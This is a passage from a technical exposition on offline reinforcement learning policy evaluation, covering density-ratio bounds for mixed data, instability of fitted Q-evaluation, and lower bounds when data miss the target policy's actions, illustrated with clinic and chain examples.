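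$$\mu = \lambda\, d^\pi + (1-\lambda)\,\nu.$$

### The density ratio is at most one over the target share

Since $\nu$ is never negative, $\mu$ is at least $\lambda d^\pi$ at every pair. Therefore

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda},$$

with equality at any pair that the target policy visits and the other records lack. If the other records contain nothing that the target policy visits, the ratio is $1/\lambda$ at every visited pair, and so are its maximum and its second moment. The error bound then becomes

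$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\lambda n}}.$$

For a fixed number of records $n$, reducing the share $\lambda$ of target-policy records from 1 to 0.25, 0.04 or 0.01 multiplies the bound by 2, 5 or 10, respectively. Since $\lambda n$ is the number of target-policy records, the bound is the same as it would be with those records alone.

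This calculation assumes that the target policy's records follow its discounted occupancy. Complete logged trajectories do not, because they contain late steps as often as early ones. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and 20 logged weeks per patient, the first week accounts for 20% of the occupancy but only 5% of the records. Ratios for first-week pairs can then be up to four times $1/\lambda$, unless the analyst reweights or subsamples the records.

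The bound improves if the other data overlap with what the target policy does. Let $C_\nu$ be the largest ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\nu$, which is the concentrability coefficient of the other data on their own. The coefficient of the mixture is then exactly

$$C = \frac{1}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)/C_\nu}.$$

The clinic's old records have a coefficient of 5. Adding target-policy data to them gives the following values, compared with a mixture whose other records are useless:

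| Target share | $C$, no overlap | Bound multiplied by | $C$, clinic's records | Bound multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 5 | 2.2 |

At the clinic, adding a small share of target-policy data changes the error little because the old records already cover the target policy. Without that overlap, the old records alone could not be used to evaluate the policy. Adding the same small share would make evaluation possible, but it would require a lot of data.

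The choice of coefficient matters most when the other data partially overlap with the target policy's occupancy. Suppose the other data match that occupancy except for one missing state-action pair, which accounts for 1% of the target policy's visits. If target-policy data make up 1% of the mixture, the maximum ratio is still 100, but the second moment is only about 2.

### Replacing target data and adding other data

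Suppose a team has 10,000 target-policy records and replaces 9,600 of them with records that have no overlap with the target policy. The target-policy share falls to 0.04, and the error bound becomes five times larger because only 400 useful records remain.

Now suppose the team instead starts with those 400 target-policy records and adds the 9,600 others, which produces the same final dataset. The coefficient rises from 1 to 25, but the number of records also rises 25-fold, so $C/n$ remains 1/400 and the bound does not change.

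Because the bound assumes Bellman completeness, under which more data can reduce the Bellman error to zero, it suggests that adding irrelevant data is harmless. If the function class is only approximately complete, some error remains even with unlimited data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square of this error under $\mu$. Under the target policy's distribution, it can be as large as $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and increasing $n$ does not offset the factor of $\sqrt{C}$. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of this kind for FQE with linear features. One of its terms is the completeness error times the square root of the maximum density ratio, so a target share of $\lambda$ can magnify the error by up to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

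A one-decision example comes close to this limit. Suppose the outcome is always 1 under the target policy's treatment and always 0 under the alternative, and the class contains only constant predictions. Regression on target-policy data alone correctly predicts 1. If the target policy's share of the data is 0.04, regression predicts 0.04, so the error for the target policy is 0.96. The root mean square error over the data is 0.196, about a fifth as large. Adding more records in the same proportions would not reduce the error for the target policy.

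The magnification is an upper limit because $\varepsilon$ also depends on the mixture. If the class fits badly only at pairs that the target policy visits, and the added records don't change the fit there, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which cancels the magnification.

With several decisions in a row, FQE can do worse than settle on a compromise. Recall the two-state example in which $\theta = 0$ is correct. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and data from the target policy, each round multiplies $\theta$ by about 0.92. If a fraction $p$ of the records come from the first state, the multiplier is

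$$\gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p}.$$

Adding records from the first state alone gives $p = 1 - 0.9\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of target-policy data. The multiplier exceeds 1 when $\lambda$ is below about 0.74. At an even mix it is 1.11, so 100 rounds multiply the initial error by more than 30,000, even though the data are unlimited, the function class contains the true values, and the concentrability coefficient is only 2.

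### Mixing whole trajectories and mixing at every action

The formula for $\mu$ describes a dataset in which each trajectory comes from a single policy. Choosing a policy at random before every action would produce very different trajectories.

A team can mix the target policy evenly with another policy by tossing a coin either once per trajectory or before every action. In this example, both policies are deterministic, they disagree in every state, and each trajectory lasts 20 steps. With one toss per trajectory, half the trajectories come from the target policy, so the ratio between such a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data is 2. With a toss before every action, a trajectory follows the target policy throughout with probability $2^{-20}$, so the ratio is $2^{20}$, about a million. If each toss picks the target policy with probability $\lambda$,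 the ratios are $1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda^{20}$.

Methods based on state-action pairs sometimes avoid this penalty. Jiang and Xie illustrate the weakness of importance sampling with a process that has one state and two actions. The target policy's action makes up half the records in this process whether the policies are mixed by trajectory or at every action, so the state-action ratio is 2. In a tree, one wrong action leaves the target policy's path for good, so mixing at every action makes the last pairs on that path as rare as the complete trajectory. A clinic that wants the $1/\lambda$ guarantee should therefore assign each patient to one policy for the whole course of treatment.

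Importance sampling also has to account for how the data were mixed. When each trajectory comes from one policy, the first action identifies that policy. For trajectories that match the target policy, the correct ratio is therefore 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step. An analyst who doesn't know how the data were mixed might estimate the behaviour policy from the frequency of actions in each state. In the one-state process, that estimate would be one half for each action at every step. The half of the trajectories that match the target policy would then each get a weight of $2^{20}$, and the estimated return would be about 524,000 times too large.

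### Recording which policy produced each sample

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how to use a label that identifies each record's source. Their method weights the records with a set of test functions and keeps the candidate Q-functions whose weighted average Bellman error is close to zero for every test function. The lowest and highest returns among these candidates form a confidence interval for the target policy's return.

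If the only test function is the constant 1, errors in different parts of the data can cancel. For example, with a target share of 0.04, a candidate could have a Bellman error of 0.24 on every target-policy record and −0.01 on every other record. The average error over the data is zero, so the candidate passes the test, but with $\gamma = 0.8$ its estimate of the return is off by 0.24/0.2 = 1.2.

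The remedy is to add one test function per source, equal to 1 on that source's records and 0 elsewhere. Each source then has to satisfy the Bellman equation on average. For $m$ sources with distributions $\mu_j$ and shares $p_j$, Zanette and Wainwright prove that the cost of using off-policy data is at most

$$K^\pi \le \max_f \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[b_f]\right)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^m p_j^2 \left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_j}[b_f]\right)^2},$$

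apart from a factor that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Here $b_f$ is the Bellman error of $f$, and the maximum is over the candidates that pass the tests. The width of the interval is proportional to $\sqrt{K^\pi/n}$, so $K^\pi$ has the same role as $C$ in the earlier bound.

If the target policy is one of the sources, with share $\lambda$, this formula gives $K^\pi \le 1/\lambda^2$. This bound is looser than necessary because the proof sums the constraints for all the sources. The target policy's constraint alone gives $1/\lambda$ for large samples, which agrees with the density-ratio calculation.

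This guarantee requires only that some candidate in the class satisfy the tests on average and have the correct return. It does not require Bellman completeness. The labels allow direct estimation of the average Bellman error over the target policy's visits. As with $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$, the guarantee covers only the return, not the values for individual patients. Extra test functions widen the interval slightly because more constraints must hold at once.

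If labels show which trajectories came from the target policy, a team could average the returns of those trajectories. The labels are more useful when the target policy is not among the sources. Zanette and Wainwright consider problems in which each policy and each candidate has a vector, and the inner product of the two vectors is the average Bellman error. If two sources supply equal shares of the data and have perpendicular unit vectors, and the target policy's vector is the average of theirs, then $K^\pi \le 2$ even though the target policy collected no data.

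### Adding random data to a million target-policy samples

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of adding other data to a fixed target-policy sample. They used six standard simulated control tasks: two with a few discrete actions (CartPole and MountainCar) and four with continuous control of simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d).

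For each task, they trained a policy online and took its final version as the target policy. They used the output of the last hidden layer of the value network from the same training run as features. The network's values were linear in these features, so the features should approximately satisfy realizability, meaning that some linear function of them represents the target policy's Q-function well.

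The target policy then generated one million samples. The researchers added 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random trajectories, which reduced the target policy's share of the data to 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. In separate tests, they instead added one million samples from one of four weaker policies. They evaluated the target policy with linear FQE, which they call fitted Q-iteration, and with LSTDQ. They repeated each experiment five times and measured the root mean square error over 100 states.

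The conditions favoured the estimators. Each method's only setting was its regularization strength, and the researchers reported the value that gave the lowest true error. A team with only offline data could not choose that value because it could not measure the true error.

For the four continuous tasks, LSTDQ had these errors:

| Task | Target data only | +0.5 million random | +1 million random | +2 million random | Total growth |
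|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.18 | 9.38 | 13.18 | 16.86 | 7.7 times |
| Walker2d | 13.88 | 32.73 | 45.61 | 67.78 | 4.9 times |
| Ant | 44.03 | 48.05 | 57.90 | 72.80 | 1.7 times |
| HalfCheetah | 24.86 | 27.54 | 30.14 | 36.66 | 1.5 times |

The average true value of the test states was about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d, so the error rose from 0.7% to 5% of the average value on Hopper and from 4% to 20% on Walker2d.

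With a target share of one third, the density ratio is at most about 3, so coverage alone could magnify a fixed approximation error by at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The error grew by no more than that on Ant and HalfCheetah, but by far more on Hopper and Walker2d. The standard deviation on HalfCheetah with the most random data was 21.32, so the increase there could be noise. On Hopper the standard deviations were between 1 and 4, much smaller than the increase.

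FQE also generally became less accurate as Wang and colleagues added random data. With data from weaker policies, its error sometimes grew exponentially from round to round. They compared this error with the difference in return between the target policy and the weaker policy, each of which had supplied half the data. The error was smaller than the difference in only five of 24 comparisons, all four on HalfCheetah and one on MountainCar. In nine, the error exceeded 1,000. In two of the failed comparisons on Hopper, the "weaker" policy had a slightly higher discounted return than the target policy, so the difference was negative and no error could have been smaller.

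Random Fourier features, which apply cosine functions to random combinations of the inputs, showed the same pattern. The results also became very sensitive to the regularization setting once the data included random trajectories. To separate the estimators' own variance from differences between training runs, one experiment kept the policy and features fixed and repeated the estimates on random subsets, each a tenth of the data. The estimates still varied widely, and generally varied more when the data included more random trajectories.

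### Why the errors grew

Wang and colleagues explain the growth with an exact formula for linear FQE. Apart from noise and regularization, each round multiplies the error in the parameters by $\gamma L$, where

$$L = \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s',\pi)^\top\right].$$

The matrix $L$ relates the features of a recorded pair to those of the next state under the target policy's action. If repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ makes some vectors grow, the estimation error grows too. In the two-state example, $L$ is the single number $(4-2p)/(4-3p)$.

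Either of two conditions prevents the error from growing exponentially. The first is Bellman completeness. The second is a very small distribution shift, meaning that in every feature direction, the average squared size of the next-step features is less than $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the recorded features. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next-step average can exceed the recorded average by only about 2%.

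A large target share does not guarantee such a small shift. FQE also computes a regression target for each random-policy record, using the target policy's action in the next state. The target policy may never visit that state, and the data may contain few examples of its action there. The $1/\lambda$ limit does not cover these state-action pairs, because they are not in the target policy's occupancy.

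*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) shows that neither condition is necessary for stability. The two-state example with a target share of 0.8 violates both, but its multiplier is about 0.98, so FQE still converges.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 random features, a deterministic environment and a Q-function that was exactly linear in the features. The data covered every feature direction, but the error still grew exponentially, though more slowly with 200 records than with 100.

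From the main experiments, they conclude that features from trained networks seem to lack completeness, even though they represent the target policy's value well. They did not measure the completeness error but inferred it by ruling out poor coverage, since the datasets contained ample target-policy data and importance sampling with the correct weights would have had low variance on them. Formal lower bounds show that coverage and realizability together are not always enough.

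### Later tests and remedies

A year later, Chang and colleagues provided more direct evidence by changing the features while keeping the coverage good. On four image-based control tasks, they mixed 100,000 samples from the target policy with 100,000 from a policy that performed about a quarter as well, so the density ratio was at most 2. They compared linear FQE on features from CURL and SPR, two general methods for learning representations without labels, and from their own method, BCRL.

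BCRL trains a network so that the reward and the expected next features are both linear in the current features. This makes linear functions of the features approximately Bellman complete. With the CURL and SPR features, the error still blew up as the number of rounds increased. Linear FQE was more accurate with the BCRL features than with either alternative, and it matched FQE with a full neural network. The neural-network results also show that not every form of FQE is as unstable as FQE on fixed features can be.

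Another remedy changes the regression instead of the features. The Bellman operator reduces the distance between functions when that distance is averaged over the target policy's occupancy, but ordinary FQE minimizes error averaged over the data. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability to this mismatch and weight each record by the ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the data distribution. If the weights are correct and the occupancy uses the same discount factor as the Bellman operator, each round multiplies the distance to the final answer by at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, without Bellman completeness.

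In the two-state example with an even mix, these weights are about 0.18 for records from the first state and 2 for records from the second. They reduce the multiplier from 1.11 to 0.92, the value for target-policy data alone. If the added data have no overlap with the target policy's occupancy, the method discards them by giving them zero weight, and it gives the target policy's records a weight of $1/\lambda$.

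Even with unlimited data, the guarantee allows a final error about 200 times that of the best approximation in the class when $\gamma = 0.99$. The theory requires a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size.

The weights are usually unknown. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) presents an iterative method for estimating them that also needs no completeness condition. The method requires the data to cover the target policy and the class of candidate ratios to contain the true one. Its analysis for full coverage also assumes that the ratio is positive wherever there are data. Data that mix random actions with those of a deterministic target policy violate this assumption, because the ratio is zero for every action the target policy would not take.

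## Why can no method succeed when the data miss what the target policy does?

If part of the target policy's return comes from state-action pairs that the data never contain, no method can estimate that return reliably. The concentrability coefficient is then infinite, and so is the error bound. The infinite bound reflects a real limit rather than a weak proof, because two environments can produce exactly the same data and still give the target policy very different returns.

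### Two environments with the same data

Suppose the target policy $\pi$ has an occupancy of 0.1 at a state-action pair $x$ that the data never contain. In environment $M_0$ the pair $x$ earns a reward of 0, and in environment $M_1$ it earns 1. The environments are otherwise identical, so the occupancies are the same in both. The return is the average reward under the occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two returns differ by

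$$J_1(\pi) - J_0(\pi) = \frac{0.1 \times (1 - 0)}{1 - 0.99} = 10.$$

Because $x$ never appears in the data, both environments generate any given dataset with the same probability. An estimator has only the dataset to work from, so its estimate $\hat{J}$ has the same distribution in both. For every dataset,

$$|\hat{J} - J_0(\pi)| + |\hat{J} - J_1(\pi)| \ge 10,$$

so the average error is at least 5 in one of the environments. An estimator that always returns $J_0(\pi)$ is perfect in $M_0$ and off by 10 in $M_1$. The midpoint is off by 5 in both, and no estimator can guarantee less.

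The argument does not depend on the number of records or the method, so neither a larger dataset nor a better algorithm would help. Held-out records do not help either, because they come from the same distribution and also lack $x$.

The return can be much more uncertain when the next state is also unknown. Suppose the target policy visits $x$ once, at the start of every trajectory. The occupancy of $x$ is then 0.01, and an unknown reward between 0 and 1 changes the return by at most 1. But if $x$ might lead either to a state where the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to one where it always receives 0, the return could change by 99.

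### The same argument for selectors

Let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ be the true Q-functions of $\pi$ in $M_0$ and $M_1$, and suppose a selector has to choose between them. The two environments have the same rewards and transitions at every pair other than $x$, so they have the same Bellman equation at those pairs. Both candidates therefore satisfy the Bellman equation at every pair in the data, whichever environment is the real one. In $M_0$, $Q_1$ has a Bellman error of 1 at $x$, where there are no records, and no error at any other pair.

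Any score computed from the data therefore has the same distribution in both environments. If a selector picks $Q_0$ with probability $p$, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ in $M_0$ and $p$ in $M_1$, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Each wrong choice gives an error of 10, twice that of the midpoint estimate. The selector can return the midpoint only if one of the candidates implies it.

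Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove a general version. If the target policy can get from a recorded pair to a missing one, infinitely many wrong functions satisfy the Bellman equation on the whole dataset. Their example has two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The first state leads to the second, and the data contain only that transition. With $\gamma = 0.99$, two candidates compare as follows:

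| Candidate | Value at the recorded pair | Value at the missing pair | Bellman error on the data | Error at the recorded pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at both pairs | 10 | 10.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Right at the recorded pair | 0 | −10.1 | 10 | 0 |

A selector that minimizes the Bellman error would choose the first candidate, even though the second has the correct value at the start of the trajectory. The same problem arises on standard benchmarks, where Fujimoto and colleagues trained neural networks with data from other policies. Directly minimizing the Bellman error produced networks with almost no Bellman error on the recorded pairs but large errors in their values.

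Guarantees for existing selectors exclude this case by assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that the data distribution gives non-zero probability to everything the target policy visits. Liu, Zhao and colleagues apply LSTDQ to pairs of candidates, and their guarantee requires the matrix in the resulting system of equations to be invertible. The matrix for $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ is not invertible, because both candidates solve the same system.

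### Pairs that are rare instead of missing

Now suppose $x$ has a probability of 0.0001 in the data distribution. The density ratio at $x$ is 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, which is finite, though large, so the earlier error bound applies and the error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. But a dataset of realistic size may still contain no record of $x$. The probability that $n$ independent records all miss $x$ is $(1-0.0001)^n$, which is 73% for 3,200 records. When they do, $M_0$ and $M_1$ are as hard to tell apart as before.

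Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, turn this into a lower bound for problems with a single decision. For any set $B$ of actions, the mean squared error of any estimator in the worst environment is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, R_{\max}^2\, \pi(B)^2 \Pr(\text{no record contains an action from } B),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible mean reward and $\pi(B)$ is the probability that the target policy picks an action in $B$. The product $R_{\max}\,\pi(B)$ is the difference between the two possible returns. Replacing it with 10 gives these limits for $M_0$ and $M_1$:

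| Records | Probability that $x$ is absent | Root mean square error in the worse environment, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.8 |
| 3,200 | 73% | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3.0 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.03 |

A selector with 3,200 records chooses the right candidate with probability at most 64%, averaged over the two environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

Records from the same trajectory are not independent, which can make a dataset more likely to miss $x$. Suppose the 3,200 records come from 160 trajectories of 20 steps, and any trajectory that reaches $x$ visits it five times. The expected number of visits is the same as with independent records, but the visits fall in fewer trajectories, so $x$ is absent from 94% of datasets.

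An analyst who does not know the data distribution cannot tell whether a missing state-action pair is rare or impossible. If a pair is absent from 3,200 independent records, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.0009. If the target policy's occupancy of that pair is 0.1, the density ratio could be anything from about 107 to infinity.

Rare states can also make a selector perform poorly if it rescales its scores using the validation data. Van der Laan and colleagues show this for a version of the LSTDQ-based selector that divides each function by its standard deviation in the sample. If a function varies mainly on rare states that the sample missed, its measured standard deviation is too small.

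### The best possible error in contextual bandits

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one step. For example, a website sees a visitor's profile (the context), recommends a film, and observes whether the visitor likes it. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, study the minimax error when nothing is known about how rewards depend on the context. The minimax error is the lowest error that an estimator can guarantee even in the environment that is worst for it.

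They fix the distribution of contexts and both policies, and vary only the rewards. The mean reward for each context and action lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and its variance is at most $\sigma^2$. If the contexts have a continuous distribution and the number of records $n$ is large enough, the minimax mean squared error is at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\rho^2\right]\left(\sigma^2 + R_{\max}^2\right)}{700\,n}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid \text{context})}{\pi_b(a \mid \text{context})},$$

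where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The factor $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]$ is $C_2$, the second moment of the density ratio. If the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action 1% of the time in every context, $C_2$ is 100, and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many records as data from the target policy itself. The constant 700 is too large for the formula to predict actual errors. But importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator have errors at most a constant factor above this limit, so the dependence on $C_2$ is real and not a weakness of those methods.

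The term with $R_{\max}^2$ remains even if rewards contain no noise. When contexts are continuous, no two visitors have exactly the same profile, so observing the reward for one context doesn't determine the reward for any other. The proof uses a weighted coin toss to assign each context and action a fixed reward of either 0 or $R_{\max}$. Because no context recurs, estimation is as hard as if the rewards were random.

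The term disappears when there are no contexts. Each action then recurs many times. Li and colleagues show that averaging each action's observed rewards is close to the best possible method when there are few actions, while importance sampling can be arbitrarily worse. A reward model that becomes accurate with more data can also do better than the limit, but Wang, Agarwal and Dudík argue that such models are often unattainable when contexts have many dimensions.

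The theorem assumes that $\rho$ is finite, so it describes the effect of poor coverage. When the behaviour policy never takes one of the target policy's actions, the two-environment argument applies and more records do not help.

### Exponential cost when the behaviour policy is fixed in advance

When a policy makes many decisions in a row, small probabilities multiply together. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where people must choose a behaviour policy before they know anything about the environment and cannot adapt it afterwards. This is realistic in medicine, where a policy may need approval before use.

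The hard case is a chain of states that works like a combination lock. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all others lead to a dead end. Only the last correct action in the chain earns a reward. Because the behaviour policy is fixed before the correct actions are chosen, the correct action in each state can be the one this policy takes least often. With $A$ actions, the policy takes that action with probability at most $1/A$, so an episode gets through all $H$ steps with probability at most $A^{-H}$.

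To turn this into a bound for OPE, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues compare two versions of the chain. The final reward is 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in one version and $\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\varepsilon$ in the other, and 0 otherwise. The target policy always takes the correct action, so these probabilities are its returns. An estimator that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ must be able to tell the versions apart, and only complete episodes provide any evidence. For small $\varepsilon$, a failure probability of at most $\delta$ therefore requires about

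$$n \ge \frac{A^H \ln(1/(4\delta))}{8\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 80 episodes could be enough to meet this limit if the target policy collected them. A uniformly random behaviour policy with two actions and 20 steps would need more than 80 million.

Xiao and colleagues prove a similar bound for finding a nearly optimal policy, on the order of $A^{\min(S-1,H)}\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states. The exponent stops growing at $S-1$ because the number of states limits the length of the chain. The problem remains manageable if either the horizon or the number of states is small.

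A non-uniform behaviour policy makes the worst case worse. If it takes its least common action one time in ten, a chain of 20 steps requires on the order of $10^{20}$ episodes, compared with $2^{20}$ under a uniform policy. The bound still holds when the behaviour policy is good, with a return within $2\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If the goal is the long-run average reward instead of a discounted or finite sum, no finite number of episodes is enough in the worst case.

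Good data exist for the chain, unlike for Chen and Jiang's tree, where no single dataset can cover all the policies. But nobody can choose the policy that would collect those data without knowing the combination. A simulator that can start from any state-action pair removes this difficulty. A chain of 20 steps has 21 states, including the dead end, so it has 42 pairs. If they are sampled equally, one record in 42 will be of the last correct pair on average. In general, the number of samples needed with such a simulator grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

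### Why choosing a policy is as hard as evaluating one

These bounds also apply to policy selection because it is no easier than OPE in the worst case. In the full proof, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues call a selection method sound if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's.

Selection reduces easily to evaluation. A team can evaluate every candidate to within $\varepsilon/2$ and choose the one with the highest estimate. The best candidate's estimate is at most $\varepsilon/2$ too low and the chosen candidate's is at most $\varepsilon/2$ too high, so the chosen candidate's true value is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best candidate's.

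The other direction shows how to evaluate a policy using nothing but a selection method:

1. Add a new starting state to the environment, with two actions. Stopping earns a known reward $r$ and ends the episode. Continuing earns nothing and leads to the original starting state.
2. Give the selection method two candidates. The first stops, so its value is $r$. The second continues and then follows $\pi$, so its value is $J(\pi)$.
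3. Add records of the new actions to the dataset. Their outcomes are known, so this requires no new data from the original environment.
4. Run the selection method with tolerance $\varepsilon'$. If it chooses to stop, $J(\pi)$ is at most $r + \varepsilon'$. If it chooses to continue, $J(\pi)$ is at least $r - \varepsilon'$.
5. Start with $r$ in the middle of the possible range of returns, keep the half that the choice indicates, and repeat until the range is no wider than $\varepsilon'$. The estimate is the midpoint of the final range.

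For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 20, the true return is 13, and the tolerance is 0.2:

| Reward for stopping | Choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | continue | 10 to 20 |
| 15 | stop | 10 to 15 |
| 12.5 | continue | 12.5 to 15 |
| 13.75 | stop | 12.5 to 13.75 |
| 13.125 | continue | 13.125 to 13.75 |
| 13.438 | stop | 13.125 to 13.438 |
| 13.281 | stop | 13.125 to 13.281 |

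The fifth choice is wrong, since stopping would earn 13.125 and continuing only 13, but the loss is within the tolerance of 0.2. The final estimate is about 13.2, so the error is about 0.2. In general, the true return can lie up to $\varepsilon'$ outside the final range, and the midpoint is at most $\varepsilon'/2$ from either end, so the error is at most $1.5\,\varepsilon'$. Setting $\varepsilon' = 2\varepsilon/3$ gives an estimate accurate to within $\varepsilon$.

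The search takes about $\log_2(V_{\max}/\varepsilon')$ steps, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. If each of the $m$ steps fails with probability at most $\delta/m$, the whole search fails with probability at most $\delta$. This holds even though every step uses the same original data, because the union bound does not require independence.

A selection method that needed few episodes would therefore yield an OPE method that also needed few. No such OPE method exists for the chain, so any sound selection method needs on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is $H-1$ because the added decision uses one of the $H$ steps.

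### When selection is easier

The proof covers the worst case, and many real comparisons are easier. If the data narrow one policy's return to between 80 and 81 and another's to between 60 and 75, the first policy is better, even though the second policy's return could still fall anywhere in a 15-point range.

The effect of missing data can also cancel out when two policies are compared. Suppose both have an occupancy of 0.1 at the same unobserved pair $x$, and only its reward is unknown. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reward could add anything from 0 to 10 to each return, but it adds the same amount to both. The data can then show which policy is better without showing how good either one is. Missing rewards affect the comparison only through the difference between the two policies' occupancies at the unobserved pairs.

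Missing data on a bad action may not matter much. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions in which the behaviour policy often takes the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but a coefficient that covers all policies can be huge because the data rarely include the bad action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the good action's average reward is 0.95, choosing it loses at most 0.05 on average, whatever the reward for the other action.

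However, good coverage of the optimal policy is not always enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a problem in which the data cover the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most 2, the optimal Q-function is one of only four candidates, and Bellman completeness holds.

The learner first chooses between two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount $\Delta$. The better action eventually leads to a state where the data contain the right final action. The other leads to a state where the right final action is one of two that the data never contain. A wrong first choice is therefore a serious mistake, because the learner would then have to guess between those two actions.

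The learner could identify the better first action from its rewards, but that takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records. It could instead trace where each action leads. Because the records are separate transitions, it would need two that share an intermediate state, and finding such a pair takes about as many records as the square root of the number of states. When $\Delta$ is small and there are many states, both methods need a very large dataset. Narrowing the optimal Q-function to a few possibilities is therefore not enough for the learner to know which policy is safe to use.

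### Can smoothness or linearity fill the gap?

The objection that the two environments are artificial is correct whenever a justified assumption rules out $M_0$ or $M_1$. For example, similar patients usually respond similarly to a treatment, so one group's records provide some information about another. How much such an assumption helps depends on how far it narrows the range of possible returns and whether anyone can check it.

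Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study single decisions. They split the target policy's value into a part that the data determine and a part that comes from actions the behaviour policy never takes. For the second part, they assume that the average outcome changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between patients. This gives an interval for the policy's value rather than a single estimate.

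Suppose a clinic has given a treatment only to patients up to the age of 60, and 70% of patients at every age recovered. The target policy would also treat patients between 60 and 80, who make up a fifth of its patients and are spread evenly over those ages. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, it lies between 50% and 90% at age 80. The average rate for the older group then lies between 60% and 80%, so the group contributes between 12 and 16 percentage points to the overall recovery rate. Without this smoothness assumption, it could contribute anything from 0 to 20.

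More records of younger patients would make the 70% more precise, but they would not narrow the interval for older ones. The interval also depends on $L$, and would be nearly twice as wide if $L$ were two percentage points per year. The data cannot confirm the value of $L$ among patients the clinic never treated. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest varying $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

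Assuming a linear relationship can fill in outcomes missing from the data. In the earlier dosing example, it gave the outcome at a dose no patient had received, although the records could not confirm that the relationship was linear. Over many decisions, even a correct linear form may not be enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) proves exponential lower bounds on the data needed, both for evaluating a policy and for finding a good one, when the true Q-function is linear in known features. These bounds hold even for the best data distribution that could be chosen in advance. The exponential bound of Xiao and colleagues also holds when known features represent every policy's value function exactly, with the number of features replacing the number of states in the exponent.

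A neural network returns a value for every state-action pair, including those absent from the data, so its output does not show where the data end. In their experiments, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues reject any policy whose FQE estimate exceeds the largest possible return by more than 100. This rule catches estimates that diverge, but it would not catch an error of 10 in the example of $M_0$ and $M_1$, because both returns are possible.

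## If the data cover the target policy, is the problem solved?

Coverage of the target policy does not solve the problem by itself. If the function class is also Bellman complete, the earlier error bound applies and evaluation is efficient. If the class is only realizable, the number of records needed can grow with the number of states, or exponentially with the number of steps, even with only two candidate functions. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that coverage and realizability are not enough for learning a good policy, and a proof followed in 2021.

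The results below use two meanings of coverage. The first, feature coverage, means that the data vary in every direction of a feature space. Data with feature coverage may still lack states that the target policy visits. The second meaning, a finite concentrability coefficient, rules out such gaps.

### Evaluation when the data cover every feature direction

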